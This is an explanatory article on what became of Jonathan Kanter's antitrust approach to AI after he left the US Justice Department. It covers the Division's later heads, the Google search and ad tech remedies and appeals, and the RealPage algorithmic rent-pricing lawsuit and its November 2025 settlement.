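# What became of Jonathan Kanter's AI antitrust agenda after he left the US Justice Department

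## What Kanter left behind and who took over

Jonathan Kanter is an American antitrust lawyer who ran the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden from late 2021 until 20 December 2024. The Senate confirmed him by 68 to 29, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Confirms Jonathan Kanter as Assistant Attorney General at DOJ Antitrust Division*. He sued several of the largest technology companies and argued that dominant firms could use their data, computing power and distribution to control artificial intelligence. He left before most of those lawsuits had reached trial, so what becomes of his approach to AI has depended on his successors, judges and the market.

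### The Division and the law it enforces

The Antitrust Division enforces federal competition law. Its head is an Assistant Attorney General, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Division alone prosecutes federal antitrust crimes, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Department of Justice Antitrust Division*, and it shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is a separate agency, run by a board of commissioners, that also handles consumer protection. The two agencies divide investigations so that a company does not face both at once over the same conduct. Because the Division is part of the Justice Department, officials above its head can overrule a decision to sue or settle.

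Most of the Justice Department's antitrust cases outside mergers rest on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as a pact between rivals to fix prices. Courts treat the clearest violations as illegal "per se", meaning the government need not prove that the agreement harmed the market. Section 2 forbids monopolization and can apply to a company acting alone. The government has to show that the company won or kept its monopoly by shutting rivals out, since holding a monopoly is not illegal by itself, and a better product is a complete defence. Mergers fall mainly under a later law, the Clayton Act of 1914.

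When a court finds a violation, it orders a remedy to end the violation and restore competition. It can make the company sell part of its business (a structural remedy) or limit how the company behaves (a conduct remedy).

### Kanter's argument about AI

Kanter set out his argument most directly in May 2024, at a workshop on competition in AI that the Division held with Stanford University. His speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks* (2024), began with the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies, the break-up of AT&T's telephone system and the 2001 judgment against Microsoft. In each case, he said, antitrust enforcement had opened an industry to new firms at a moment of technological change.

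Kanter saw a risk that the pattern would not hold for AI. Building a large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, and companies that already have both start well ahead. Network effects, by which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, could then turn that head start into lasting control. Companies already powerful in the digital economy also had a strong motive to control whatever might displace them.

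Kanter also warned that without competition among AI developers, the creators whose writing, pictures and journalism go into generative AI could face monopsony power "on levels we have never seen before". A monopsony is a market in which one buyer is so dominant that sellers must take what it offers. He had the same worry about doctors and patients whose health data feeds AI models. The argument depends heavily on copyright, because competition among buyers raises the price of a work only if they have to buy it. Kanter himself said that competition would have to work together with intellectual property law.

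Kanter briefly addressed pricing software, arguing that rivals who combine to set prices are acting together whether or not an algorithm helps them, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies as it stands.

That last claim was the easiest to turn into a lawsuit. The worry about data and computing power is harder to litigate, because a large advantage in either does not violate Section 2 unless a company uses it to exclude others. At Stanford, Kanter described what dominant firms "may" do. He did not accuse any AI company of breaking the law or give any measurements of concentration in AI markets.

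In his farewell address on 17 December 2024 (*Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Farewell Address*), Kanter recalled Project Gretzky, an effort from the start of his tenure to study emerging industries before they produced cases. The project was named for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and the advice to skate to where the puck is going. Its staff looked at AI before large language models and pricing algorithms were everyday subjects. Kanter also hired data scientists who understood AI, as well as technologists and behavioural economists, and renamed the Economic Analysis Group the Expert Analysis Group to reflect the mix. By his count, the Division had about 150 more people than when he arrived.

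As part of this work, the Division had developed a framework for remedies in monopolization and collusion cases. Under it, a remedy should protect the next generation of competitors as well as repair the market where the violation took place. This matters for AI because a case about an older product can end in an order that covers a newer one.

Two pieces of Kanter's advice to his successors bear on AI. He said the Division must get better at examining algorithms as they come to run more of the economy, and that price fixing by software is still price fixing. He also called it a myth that less competition at home helps the United States compete abroad. In his view, the country gains nothing overseas when a dominant American company mistreats a small one. He cited seven firms' 57% share of the S&P 500's rise over two years as evidence of dependence on a few companies. The figure shows how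 concentrated investors' gains were, but it is weak evidence about whether those companies had suppressed competition.

He worried most about funding. Expert witnesses could cost up to $30 million in a single case, and a March 2024 law had cut off the Division's access to unspent merger-filing fees.

### What was pending in December 2024

When Kanter left, the government had more monopoly cases pending than at any time since the early 1900s, Bloomberg reported in *DOJ Antitrust Cop Leaves Behind Record Number of Monopoly Cases* (2024). Kanter had inherited the most important one for AI, the Google search case, which the Justice Department filed in October 2020, during the first Trump administration. His division took it through trial and won a ruling in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized search. A month before he left, the department asked the court to order Google to sell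 its Chrome browser.

A second Google case, over the technology for buying and selling online display advertising, was awaiting a decision. Four suits filed in 2024 had no trial dates: those against Apple over smartphones, Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster over concert tickets, Visa over debit cards, and RealPage over software that recommends rents to landlords. Of these cases, only the Google search and RealPage suits dealt directly with AI or pricing algorithms.

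Investigations are harder to list because the Division seldom confirms them. Kanter had said at Stanford that the Division was "actively examining the AI ecosystem" through policy work and enforcement. His farewell address named no open AI investigation, and the public learned of particular inquiries from press reports.

Kanter also left policy statements, which have less force than a lawsuit. The 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the Division wrote with the FTC, explain how the agencies judge mergers, including those that entrench a dominant company. They do not bind courts, and a later administration can withdraw them. Over three years, the Division had filed 43 briefs in other people's cases. Some were "statements of interest", in which the government tells a trial court how it reads the law. Earlier that December, a federal court in Washington State had relied on one when it concluded that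 algorithmic price-fixing can be illegal per se. A successor could stop filing such statements, but that would not undo the ruling.

### The succession

| Period | Head of the Division | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 to 20 January 2025 | Doha Mekki | Acting; formerly Kanter's principal deputy |
| January to March 2025 | Omeed Assefi | Acting |
| March 2025 to 12 February 2026 | Gail Slater | Confirmed by the Senate |
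| February to June 2026 | Omeed Assefi | Acting |
| From late June 2026 | Stanley Woodward | Associate Attorney General, in temporary charge |

The choice of Slater suggested continuity. The Senate confirmed her on 11 March 2025 by 78 votes to 19, with most opposition from Democrats, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's DOJ Antitrust Chief Gail Slater Wins Senate Confirmation* (2025). She had spent ten years as an antitrust lawyer at the FTC, worked on technology policy in the first Trump White House and advised JD Vance when he was a senator, according to her official profile, the Department of Justice's *Abigail Slater* (2026). Kanter, who had worked with her in private practice, told Bloomberg she was a "great person and dedicated public servant".

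Slater broke with Kanter early on mergers. Kanter had announced that he would accept only settlements that fully restored competition, and he preferred to sue. Slater had publicly committed to bringing back negotiated settlements, provided the remedies were targeted. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) describes their return as the defining shift in merger enforcement after Kanter and Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC.

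### Slater on AI

In September 2025 Slater gave two speeches on competition in AI, and much of what she said resembled Kanter's arguments. *Unleashing Innovation the American Way* (Slater, 2025), delivered at Georgetown University, drew on almost the same history as he had. Its fullest example was the government's 1956 settlement with AT&T, which opened the company's patents, including those on the transistor, to others. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore later credited the case with letting the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

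Slater also used AT&T to answer the argument that America needs its giant companies to beat China. In the litigation that led to its break-up in the 1980s, AT&T had warned that weakening a national champion would make the country lose the Cold War. "National champions are too often national chokepoints," Slater said. Kanter had given his successors the same advice nine months earlier.

Kanter and Slater agreed on regulation too. Slater's speech at Fordham University later that month, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition* (2025), compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel. Regulation sets rules for a whole industry in advance, which can steer its research and burden small companies most, while antitrust responds to a particular company's conduct after the fact. In his farewell address, Kanter had endorsed the view of Robert Jackson, who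 led the Division in the 1930s, that regulating competition is better than regulating monopolies.

Case-by-case enforcement is slow. The remedy ruling in the Google search case came in September 2025, almost five years after the Justice Department filed the case. It ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies. At Fordham, Slater cited the ruling as proof that the Division was already winning battles over AI.

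Slater developed the point about data further than Kanter had. A product with more users collects more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Because the supply of public text is finite, she expected private data to become more valuable and companies to buy other businesses to obtain data or keep it from rivals. Here she cited the 2023 Merger Guidelines, so at least one of Kanter's policy statements was still in use. She also favoured open models, which developers can build on without depending on a single supplier, and warned that monopolists may use privacy as a pretext for withholding data.

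Slater's main addition was a concern that choices made in building a foundation model, the general-purpose system underneath many AI products, can carry one set of preferences into all of them. Echoing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, she described this as a risk of "top-down ideological bias". She proposed competition as the remedy, because users can choose among different approaches if rivals can enter the market. The Division had already told a court in July 2025 that antitrust law can protect competition between viewpoints, in a case about news and the removal of rival viewpoints from online platforms.

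Kanter had also touched on speech, complaining in his farewell address that powerful platforms controlled which messages to promote. Slater went further by making bias in the product itself a reason for antitrust concern. Section 2 could apply to a company that shut out competing chatbots, but it does not forbid a slanted chatbot. The competitors would not necessarily differ in outlook either, particularly if they train on much the same text.

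She also left something out. Neither speech took up Kanter's warning about AI companies' buying power over writers and artists.

### Slater's removal and the Division since

Slater's authority was already in doubt when she gave those speeches. In January 2025, while Assefi was acting head, the Division had sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of business networking equipment, for about $14 billion. The department settled in June, days before trial. HPE agreed to sell a line of wireless equipment for small businesses and to license the source code of some of Juniper's AI software for managing networks. In July the department dismissed two of Slater's deputies, Roger Alford and William Rinner. Alford then publicly accused officials above Slater of letting well-connected lobbyists shape the settlement. The department replied that it had decided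 the case on the merits.

HPE–Juniper was one of several disputes between Slater and the department's leadership. She quit on 12 February 2026 while the White House was trying to remove her, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* (2026). Live Nation's shares rose by as much as 5.8% on the news, a sign that investors now thought a settlement of Kanter's lawsuit more likely. Assefi, again the acting head, then oversaw a settlement that CBS News called controversial.

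Assefi had long planned to leave in June, when his first child was due. Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, took over direct oversight late that month without a formal announcement, as Law360 reported in *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* (2026). President Trump nominated Adam Candeub, general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, on 21 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Nominates FCC Lawyer Adam Candeub to Head Antitrust Division at Justice* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on his nomination on 5 August, which Senator Grassley opened with the statement *Grassley Opens Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Antitrust AAG* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have confirmed him. Woodward was still defending the department's antitrust decisions in September, so he seems to have still been running the Division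 temporarily in December 2026.

Woodward's outlook is very different from Kanter's. *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that he had described merger reviews largely as a tax on dealmaking and had rejected at least two challenges that the Division's staff recommended. The department answered that he supports merger enforcement, including lawsuits, when appropriate. In Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* (2026), Woodward argues that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials. That argument supports overruling career staff, but it applies less to Slater, whom the president had appointed and the Senate had confirmed.

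State attorneys general, who can bring their own antitrust cases, have taken over some of the initiative. Primack (2026), in *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement*, called them the country's top antitrust enforcers and reported that the Justice Department was unhappy about it. Kanter had thanked them in his farewell address and said that federal antitrust policy could not succeed without strong state enforcement.

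## The Google search remedies and generative AI

On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had violated Section 2 by maintaining monopolies in general internet search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Google paid Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers more than $26 billion a year to make its search engine the exclusive default on their products, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022.

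Mehta found that these contracts kept rivals weak by depriving them of data. A search engine improves by recording what people type and which results they choose, and the contracts closed about half the search market to rivals. Because rivals' results stayed worse, Apple and the others had good reason to pick Google again at the next renewal. By 2020 Google handled nearly 90% of American searches, up from 80% in 2009, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%. Bing's record on Windows computers suggests how much a default matters. Microsoft's browser uses Bing unless the user changes the setting, and the extra searches there had helped bring Bing's quality nearly level with Google's. The payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

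### How the case reached AI

Generative AI hardly came up at the 2023 trial, but it was central to the three-week remedies hearing in 2025 because chatbots could answer many of the questions that people would otherwise type into Google. Many chatbots look up current information in a search index, so their developers need some of the same data as a search company. They also need to reach users, and having their chatbots preset on phones is one of the best ways to do that. An Apple executive testified that AI firms might threaten Google more in the coming years than its existing search rivals did.

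This was close to Kanter's general warning about AI, but here the government had already proved a violation and could ask a judge to act on it.

### Two proposals and a judgment

Kanter's Division filed its proposed final judgment on 20 November 2024. Mehta's timetable called for a revised version after both sides had gathered more evidence. The department filed one on 7 March 2025 and explained the changes in its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). Mehta decided on the remedies on 2 September 2025. On 5 December he entered the final judgment and explained its wording in a *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

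| Subject | November 2024 proposal | March 2025 revision | Mehta's rulings, September and December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | Google must sell it | Same | No sale |
| Android operating system | Google may sell it at the outset to avoid limits on how it uses it; the court may order a sale later | Only the possible later sale remains | No sale |
| Default payments | Ban on payments related to search | Same, but Google may pay Apple for other things | Payments allowed without exclusivity; partners can change defaults every year |
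| Data sharing | Rivals get index, user and advertising data | Same in substance, with more detail | One-time copy of some index data, plus some user data; no advertising data |
| Publishers | May opt out of AI training | Same | No opt-out ordered |
| AI investments | Google must sell its stakes in AI rivals and buy no more | Prior notification of future deals | Apparently no notification duty |
| Gemini app | Google may not use it to favour its search engine | Same in substance | Ban on exclusive distribution deals |

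The most important change in March was to let Google keep its AI investments. The November proposal would have barred Google from holding any interest in a search rival or in a company with a competing "query-based AI product", such as a chatbot that answers questions, and would have made it sell the stakes it already had. Under the revision, Google would only have to notify the government before investing in, collaborating with or acquiring an actual or potential competitor in search or search advertising.

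The U.S. Department of Justice said evidence gathered since November indicated that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", but it did not describe that evidence. The department was still concerned that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice instead.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had received large investments from Google, objected to the November proposal. It told the court that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's value, make it harder to raise money, and benefit much larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google itself. Anthropic was defending its own interests, but its concern was valid, because a ban would have removed one of the few investors able to pay for frontier models even as it made AI developers more independent of Google. A gradual sale might have done less damage than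 a quick one.

Prior notification was a much weaker measure. Companies already have to report large acquisitions under merger law, so the duty would have mattered most for smaller stakes and collaborations. The government would still have had to go to court to stop a deal.

The change came under Omeed Assefi, then the Division's acting head, as the Senate did not confirm Slater until four days after the filing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), filed in the same case nine days before that filing, includes Assefi's name and title. The public record does not show who approved the change. Karl Herrmann, a lawyer in the Division, signed the filing for the United States, and the other federal lawyers listed include neither Assefi nor Slater. Slater's Division then defended the revised proposal at the hearing.

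The revision also used some of the political language that later appeared in Slater's speeches on AI. Its introduction said that Americans had to accept Google's "shifting, ideological preferences" in return for a search engine they might enjoy.

Mehta does not appear to have adopted prior notification. His December opinion lists the main measures he took from the government's proposals, and the department's 2026 appeal brief describes the judgment in detail. Neither mentions a duty to report AI investments, but both are summaries, so they are not conclusive. If Mehta did omit the duty, nothing remains of Kanter's attempt to use this case to limit Google's stakes in AI companies.

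The publishers' opt-out failed too. It would have let websites keep their content out of the training of Google's language models, and it was the part of the proposal closest to Kanter's concern for writers and artists. The government had kept it in the proposal in March, but Mehta rejected it.

### Mehta's reasoning

Mehta saw AI as a reason to extend the remedies to new products, but also as a reason to be less severe about payments.

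Google objected to including AI companies, arguing that chatbots were outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta answered that Google must not be able to extend its dominance in search to AI. He relied on the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, in which the court had extended a remedy to server software because it threatened Microsoft's monopoly in much the same way as the products considered at trial. Google had also weakened its objection by proposing that the ban on exclusive contracts cover AI products.

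The judgment therefore stops Google from using exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini, its chatbot. It also lets AI developers apply to become "qualified competitors", which are entitled to Google's data. An applicant must meet security and privacy standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete "in or with" the search markets. Because competing "with" those markets is enough, a chatbot developer can qualify without building a conventional search engine.

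Google must also supply qualified competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years, an arrangement called syndication. A company can use this service for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls each year after that. Mehta wanted rivals to have good results to offer while they built their own indexes, without depending on Google permanently. The Justice Department had asked for ten years of syndication.

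In December the two sides disagreed about which AI products the judgment should cover. The government's definition covered any product that used generative AI. Mehta thought this was far too broad, since it would include features in Gmail and Google Photos that have nothing to do with search. He limited the definition to products, such as general chatbots, whose "principal functions" include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information.

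Mehta also agreed with Google that qualified competitors should have to renew their status every year. Otherwise, he thought, a company could obtain the data and then abandon its plan to compete. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no difficulty.

Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome on causation grounds. Under the standard he applied, a more drastic remedy needs stronger evidence that the illegal conduct produced or preserved the monopoly. He found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's power but were not its only source. In his view, that justified making Google share data but not making it sell Chrome.

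In December he wrote that evidence was the key to each decision and that there could be no remedy "absent a factual basis to support it". But where he still had doubts about a term after weighing the evidence, he resolved them in the government's favour.

Mehta acknowledged that banning default payments "could bring about a much-needed thaw" in the search market. Phone and browser makers would have to look elsewhere for the money, and Apple might find it worthwhile to enter search. But the companies might also lose income, raise prices or spend less on new features. Mehta could not say with any certainty that these harms would occur, but he refused the ban because of the risk.

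Mehta was more comfortable not banning Google's payments for default placements because AI developers had more money to compete for those placements than traditional search rivals did. He said he would reconsider a ban if his other remedies did not substantially restore competition.

### Whether the remedies are strong enough

Most criticism of the judgment on appeal concerns those payments. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger antitrust enforcement, objects in *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* that Mehta condemned payment for defaults in 2024 and then allowed it to continue. Eight economists, legal experts and technologists make a similar case in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*. State enforcers, quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, warn that Google would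 be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

The main argument for allowing payments is that most people prefer Google. Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, made this argument in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026), citing testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they choose Google for its quality. Mehta also had evidence from a study suggesting that a payment ban would cut Google's market share significantly but leave consumers worse off, because many would end up with a search engine they liked less.

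As the U.S. Department of Justice points out, that study was not designed to measure the long-run benefits of competition. Google's quality depends partly on data it gathered through illegal contracts, so users' present preference for Google is a poor guide to what they would choose in a competitive market. Bing's improvement on Windows supports the government on this point, but it does not show how many users a rival would win or whether Apple would build a search engine.

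Mehta's assumption about AI companies is also open to question. A well-funded developer can bid for a default placement, but Google earns more from each search, so it can pay more. Mehta recognized this and could only hope that Google would not outbid the newcomers. The government draws the opposite lesson from AI's rise, arguing that a payment ban imposed several years from now may come too late if chatbots have opened a brief chance to loosen Google's hold on search.

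Apple, Samsung and Mozilla, whose products carry Google search, have filed briefs in the appeal. So have Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI, the three companies Mehta named as likely to qualify for Google's data, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group.

### The appeals

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause some of the remedies. The Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs on 3 February, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Slater was still head of the Division and left nine days later.

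Google wants to overturn the whole case. Its 100-page opening brief of 22 May argued that Mehta had applied the wrong legal standard at nearly every stage, according to PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google says that a contract is not exclusive if the other company can still deal with rivals, and that it won its placements with the best product and price. It also argues that Mehta should have worked out how much rivals would have gained without the contracts, and restored no more than that. The government replies that nobody can reconstruct more than ten years of lost competition, and that a company that broke the law should bear the uncertainty. By October, Google had summarized its case as "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

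If the appeals court throws out the finding against Google, the judgment will no longer stand, and AI companies will lose their right to Google's data.

The government's appeal is much narrower than Kanter's original proposal. The government states in a footnote to its brief that it no longer seeks a sale of Chrome, and it challenges only the refusal of a payment ban. It first made this argument on 28 July, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), and repeated it in the final version of the brief on 21 October. Both versions were filed after Slater left, and Stanley Woodward is the first lawyer listed on the October one. The department has therefore continued to seek the payment ban that Kanter's Division proposed, even under an official with a very different view of antitrust.

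The government's argument depends on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had illegally acquired stock in General Motors. The trial judge declined to order du Pont to sell the stock because innocent shareholders would suffer. The Supreme Court overruled him, holding that a court must first identify remedies that will restore competition and may consider hardship to others only when choosing among them. The government says Mehta considered hardship too early, refusing the payment ban because of possible harm to Google's partners without first deciding whether the other remedies would work without it.

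This is a strong argument because Mehta himself wrote that leaving the payments in place could "blunt the effectiveness of the remedies imposed". But the du Pont case is not an exact match. Selling the stock directly undid the illegal acquisition, whereas most of Mehta's findings concerned exclusive contracts, which he has already banned. The exception is his finding that payments to Apple harmed competition in their own right, by discouraging the company from entering search. Appeals courts also give trial judges considerable freedom over remedies, so the government has to show that Mehta made a legal error, not just a questionable choice.

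A government victory would not ban the payments immediately, because the department has asked the D.C. Circuit appeals court to send the question back to Mehta for another decision under the correct test. The department and Google jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The October brief still described oral argument as "not yet scheduled".

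### Putting the judgment into practice

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but in late May Google did not yet have to hand over any data (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). The five-member Technical Committee that advises the government on enforcing the judgment had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for qualified competitors.

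The two sides later returned to court before Mehta, disputing how to carry out his order. Google accused the department and the states of demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond what he had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Delay favours Google because the remedies last six years, and Mehta had expected data sharing to take years to affect competition even without delays. The ban on exclusive contracts has so far been more immediate for AI developers than the promised access to data.

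### The advertising technology case

Kanter's Division was more directly responsible for the second Google case, which it filed in January 2023 over advertising technology. Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts of that business. In September 2026 she refused to break it up and instead ordered Google to open its technology to competitors. The department praised the order but left open an appeal of the refusal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google is appealing. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes that the department and the FTC have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, including the FTC's case against Meta. Monopolization trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

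## Algorithmic pricing and the RealPage case

On 23 August 2024 Kanter's Division and eight states sued RealPage, a Texas company and the largest American provider of software for setting apartment rents. The suit applied Kanter's view that price fixing by software is still price fixing. RealPage denies wrongdoing and settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, so the government never had to prove its claims about the software at trial.

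### How the software set rents

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explained the settlement to the court, describes RealPage's two main pricing products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar. RealPage collected data from the property management programs in which landlords record leases, payments and occupancy. The data included signed leases, renewal offers, rental applications and expected occupancy, which competitors cannot normally see. A public listing, for example, gives the asking rent but not the discount a tenant negotiated or the number of leases about to end.

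RealPage used this data to train models that predict, for instance, how likely a tenant is to renew. It also fed rivals' data into the software for each rent calculation. The software then recommended a rent for each floor plan, which the landlord could accept or reject.

An invented example shows how rivals' data could weaken competition. A landlord has ten empty apartments that used to rent for $2,000 a month. The software uses the landlord's own records and public listings to estimate that eight would rent at $2,000, bringing in $16,000 a month, and all ten at $1,900, bringing in $19,000, so it recommends $1,900.

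Now suppose the software also has confidential data from two competing buildings nearby. Both are almost full, and their tenants are renewing at $2,000 or more. Since renters have few alternatives, the software estimates that all ten apartments would rent at $2,000, for $20,000 a month, so it recommends no cut. The competitors use the same software, which also has this landlord's data, so they have less reason to cut their own rents.

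The software might also suggest a bigger rent cut if rivals' data showed that their buildings were emptying. RealPage insists that its data historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025). The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which criticized the settlement, cites research linking heavy use of pricing software to faster falls in rents when demand looks weak.

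But the government also accused RealPage of building in features that favoured increases. The software used competitors' rents to set a price floor and ceiling, and it could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. In the example, a floor of $1,950 would have ruled out the cut to $1,900 even if the models supported it. Another feature raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. RealPage could also affect the price by reducing the number of apartments the software aimed to fill.

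Landlords could turn on "auto-accept" to adopt recommendations automatically, while rejecting one took time and effort. RealPage also held meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and market trends.

### The government's claims

The lawsuit made two claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The first was that landlords had agreed to share confidential information through RealPage. The second was that they had aligned how they set rents by agreeing to use the software as RealPage had designed it. The second claim is broader, because landlords could align their rents through common pricing rules even without sharing data.

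The government also claimed under Section 2 that RealPage had monopolized or tried to monopolize the market for rent-setting software. RealPage's contracts with landlords had given it a huge store of confidential data, and the government argued that other software companies could not compete unless they collected data in the same way.

On 7 January 2025, after Kanter had left, the government added six large landlords to the case: Greystar, LivCor, Camden, Willow Bridge, Cortland and Pinnacle. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

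### The per se rule and the private cases

Section 1 requires an agreement, which is harder to show when each landlord contracts with a software company and never speaks to competing landlords. Another difficulty is how a court should judge the agreement. Under the per se rule, which covers agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide customers, the plaintiff need not prove that the companies had market power or that prices rose, and the defendants cannot argue that their prices were reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires evidence of harm to competition and lets defendants point to benefits.

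Kanter's Division had tried to settle both questions by filing statements of interest in private lawsuits. In March 2024 it and the FTC filed one in a New Jersey case in which guests accused Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. The agencies argued that competitors can agree through a common algorithm without communicating directly. They also argued that agreeing on a starting price is price fixing even if the hotels often charge something else.

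The judge nevertheless dismissed the case in September 2024, and the guests appealed. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar lawsuit over Las Vegas hotels. The hotel cases were weaker than the RealPage case in one important way, because the guests had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

Judge Robert Lasnik issued the Washington State ruling that Kanter cited in his farewell address in December 2024. Renters had sued landlords and Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, and Lasnik held that the alleged agreement would be illegal per se. He was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he had to assume the renters' allegations were true. A year earlier, a federal judge in Tennessee had let renters' claims against RealPage proceed but applied the rule of reason.

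In its case against RealPage, the federal government alleged that the company and the landlords using it had enough power in each local market to harm renters. The rule of reason requires that kind of evidence, so the case did not depend on the per se rule.

### The November 2025 settlement

Slater's Division filed its settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. "Competing companies must make independent pricing decisions," she said in the department's announcement, *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information*. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

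The settlement has different rules for "runtime", when the software calculates a rent for a particular building, and for training the models beforehand:

| Stage | Main rule | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | No confidential data that RealPage has collected from other owners | Some data from outside the local area for buildings with too little history; surveys from before October 2024 |
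| Training | Other owners' confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Rent data can train only one model, which predicts renewals after a landlord has approved an offer |
| Geographic detail in training | Nothing narrower than nationwide | RealPage's three existing models can use statewide detail |

The runtime rule is stricter because data used at runtime directly affects the rent a landlord charges now. If a nearby competitor's occupancy rises on Monday, the software could recommend a higher rent on Tuesday. A model can learn from older data from across a state how tenants generally respond to a rent increase, without revealing what a nearby competitor is doing. In its guide for companies, *Practical Takeaways From the DOJ's Algorithmic Pricing Settlement*, the law firm Paul, Weiss also reads the terms as treating runtime use as the greater risk.

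RealPage also had to change the software. Landlords must choose their own auto-accept settings, and RealPage cannot pressure them to accept a recommendation. Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the price floor as they can rise above the ceiling. RealPage can no longer artificially reduce the number of apartments the software aims to fill.

A monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. RealPage also agreed to help the government pursue the remaining landlords, including by making at least 25 employees available for interviews.

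Slater's Division defended the terms by comparing them with what it would have sought at trial: orders against sharing confidential data, against features that align prices and against discussions of pricing at RealPage's meetings. The settlement deals with all three and avoids the risk of losing. The Division also gave up little by settling without a fine, because the government generally cannot obtain fines in a civil Sherman Act case. But unlike the settlement, a trial could have produced a ruling that the conduct was illegal, which renters could have used as evidence in their own lawsuits.

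In RealPage's announcement of the settlement, its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the department had shown a "willingness to bless the legality of RealPage's prior and planned product changes". The company had already begun letting customers exclude confidential data when calculating rents, according to Common Dreams, so part of what the settlement required was under way.

### Whether the settlement still permits coordination

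Critics of the settlement argue that landlords could still coordinate through older data, public data or information they enter themselves. Several of these objections depend on the wording of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

The objection about older data is partly right, because RealPage can keep training its models on competitors' confidential data once it is a year old. But it cannot use that data to calculate a market rent or train a model to recognize conditions in a particular city. The exception for old surveys allows some competitors' data at runtime, but that data becomes less useful each year.

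The American Antitrust Institute also objects to an exception for information that landlords obtain about their competitors and enter into the software. It argues that RealPage can use this information both at runtime and in training. The text clearly forbids using it in training, but the main ban does not cover its use at runtime. RealPage cannot pass one landlord's entries to another, but a landlord who learns a competitor's confidential rents could use them to get a recommendation for its own building. The government told the court that recommendations would depend only on a landlord's own confidential data and public data, which is a stricter limit than the text sets.

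Another complaint is that the definitions might let RealPage use confidential data from all its customers at runtime, and exclude only data from landlords who do not use the software. This is unlikely, because the text defines the restricted data as belonging to the owners of properties that receive RealPage's recommendations, which plainly includes customers. But the drafting is confusing, and RealPage would have an incentive to exploit any doubt.

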